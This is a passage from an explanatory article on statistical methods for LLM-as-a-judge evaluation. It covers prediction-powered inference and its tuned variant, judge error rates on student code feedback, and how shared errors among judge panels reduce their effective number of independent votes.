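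The experts could instead mark a random sample of the model's responses and report the share that are right, without using a judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues derive a condition for when the corrected judge score is more precise than this direct estimate, given the same number of labels. With L2L's rates and unlimited judged responses, the condition holds when the model's true accuracy is between about 27% and 87%. Outside that range, the direct estimate is more precise.

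### Combining a small labelled sample with many verdicts

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids the inversion. It measures how much the judge's score exceeds the experts' on a random labelled sample, then subtracts that excess from the judge's score on the unlabelled responses. Suppose a judge passes 63% of 1,000 unlabelled responses. Experts label another 100 drawn in the same way and pass 60, while the judge passes 64. The judge's score is 4 points too high on the sample, so the corrected score is 59%.

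A tuned version, PPI++, decides how much to rely on the judge:

estimate = experts' score on the sample + λ × (judge's score on the rest − judge's score on the sample).

With λ = 1 this gives 59% again, and with λ = 0 it uses only the experts' grades and gives 60%. The method sets λ to minimise the expected variance, so a poor judge gets little weight.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, tuned PPI is at least as precise as plain PPI, and plain PPI is more precise than the inverted formula unless the judge is perfect. They tested the methods on human preferences between pairs of chatbot answers, labelling 10% of each set of 414 to 494 comparisons. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide for tuned PPI and 76 to 96 for the inverted formula.

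That is a large improvement, but over a poor alternative, and the judges contributed almost nothing to it. The 41 to 49 human labels alone would have given intervals of about 24 to 26 points. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 were poor at predicting which answer a person would prefer, with J between 0.14 and 0.46.

L2L is more useful because its J is 0.77. For a model that is 60% accurate, 100 expert labels plus a very large number of L2L verdicts would be about as informative as 260 expert labels alone. For a model that is 10% accurate, they would be about as informative as only 140. These figures follow from the squared correlation ρ² between verdicts and labels, which is 0.61 at 60% accuracy and 0.29 at 10%.

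Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use below 0.2. Arawjo's software, evalstats, applies PPI automatically and requires at least 15 human labels. Arawjo also warns against running significance tests on raw judge scores, even after a check finds high agreement with humans. In the paper's simulations with numeric marks, spurious differences between models were most common when agreement was "almost perfect" by the usual standards.

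PPI needs a random labelled sample from each model, because how much the judge inflates a score depends on the model's accuracy. The inverted formula, by contrast, can reuse its rates on a stronger or weaker model if those rates stay the same. Fiedler found the tuned method the most dependable of those tested when each model had its own labels, although in biology it put Gemma 14.9 points ahead of Qwen when the true lead was 4.8.

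### Fourteen judges of code feedback

A judge can accept most wrong outputs and still produce a nearly correct score. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and the same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Experts spent about 200 hours labelling the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid.

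Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback, but they also accepted more than 75% of the invalid feedback (the false-positive rate). Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest true-negative rate, at 53.5%, but the lowest true-positive rate, at 83.8%.

Suppose a judge accepts 96% of valid items and 75% of invalid ones. If 92.5% of a model's feedback is valid, the judge would give the model a score of 94.4%, only about two points too high, and would agree with the experts about 91% of the time. If only 50% of the feedback is valid, the judge would give a score of 85.5%.

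These rates shouldn't be applied to L2L, because many different comments on a faulty program can be valid and the judges had no reference feedback to compare them with. The judges saw the problem, the student's program, the test results and a corrected program written by the model under test.

In a study by Jain and colleagues, the worst single judge's estimate of a model's share of valid feedback was off by 17.6 points. A majority vote reduced the largest error to 14.8 points, or 4.8 after the researchers repaired many of the missing or badly formatted verdicts. A veto, which marks an item invalid if at least four of the 14 judges reject it, had a largest error of 2.8 points.

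The veto still accepted 69% of the invalid items. Its score was close because it also rejected 4.5% of the valid ones, and there were so few invalid items that the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. Jain and colleagues needed the expert labels to set the threshold at four, and a different mix of valid and invalid feedback could require a different threshold.

Their second method is a regression built on the score formula. For model i and judge j, the expected share of accepted feedback is

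Pᵢⱼ = gᵢ × TPRⱼ + (1 − gᵢ) × FPRⱼ,

where gᵢ is the share of the model's feedback that is valid. Fourteen models and 14 judges give 196 observed shares and 42 unknowns: one g for each model and two rates for each judge. The regression finds the values that best fit all 196 shares while staying close to the expert labels.

Without any labels, the regression's largest error was 15.8 points, because you can't tell from the observed shares alone that all the judges are lenient. With labels for one model's feedback, the regression did as well as the best vote, and with labels for five models, its reported largest error fell to 1.2 points. But using five of the six labelled sets leaves only one for testing, so the 1.2 appears to be an average of six single errors, whereas the veto's 2.8 is the worst of six.

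The regression assumes that each judge's rates are the same for every model, but the veto's results cast some doubt on this. If the veto's overall rates had applied to GPT-4's feedback, which was 86.5% valid, GPT-4's score would have been more than 5 points too high, but no error exceeded 2.8 points.

### Judges that share their errors

All 14 judges accepted the same 26% of the invalid code feedback items, so no voting rule could have rejected them. If each judge had accepted 75–80% of the invalid items independently of the others, all 14 would have accepted only about 2–4% of them.

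In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether Jev, a decision model, makes different mistakes from ordinary LLM judges. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no reasoning. From each of seven sets of essays, dialogues and assistant answers, they took the 12 errors about which Jev was most confident, 84 in total, and had three ordinary LLM judges grade the same items.

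The LLM judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96.0% of their verdicts. If their errors had been independent, given the criterion and the correct mark, the figure would have been 50.3%. The figure for a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, was 86.5%, compared with an expected 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of Jev's errors.

Some of these "errors" may be due to questionable labels. Among items with several human raters, most of Jev's confident errors were on those where the raters had disagreed. The tasks also used graded scales, and none involved a STEM solution with a single correct result. Still, combining the judges gave no significant improvement over the best single judge, including on a separate set of chemistry answers.

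Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, puts a number on the loss. If k judges' errors have an average pairwise correlation r, the panel is worth about

k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.391 when deciding whether one sentence follows from another, so together they were worth 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the total above 1/0.391, or 2.6.

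The nine-judge panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member on 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost always have been right. Weighting the votes by accuracy, or using a model of each judge's errors, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten open-weight judges, which together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

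For L2L, multiplying the judges' separate error rates would therefore underestimate how often they all accept the same wrong proof. Three independent judges that each accepted 17% of wrong responses would all accept the same one only 0.5% of the time. Grayzel's three L2L proof judges all passed the same flawed proof far more often than that. A benchmark builder who uses a panel can treat the panel's final verdict as that of one judge, measure its two error rates on expert-labelled responses, and put those rates into the score formula.
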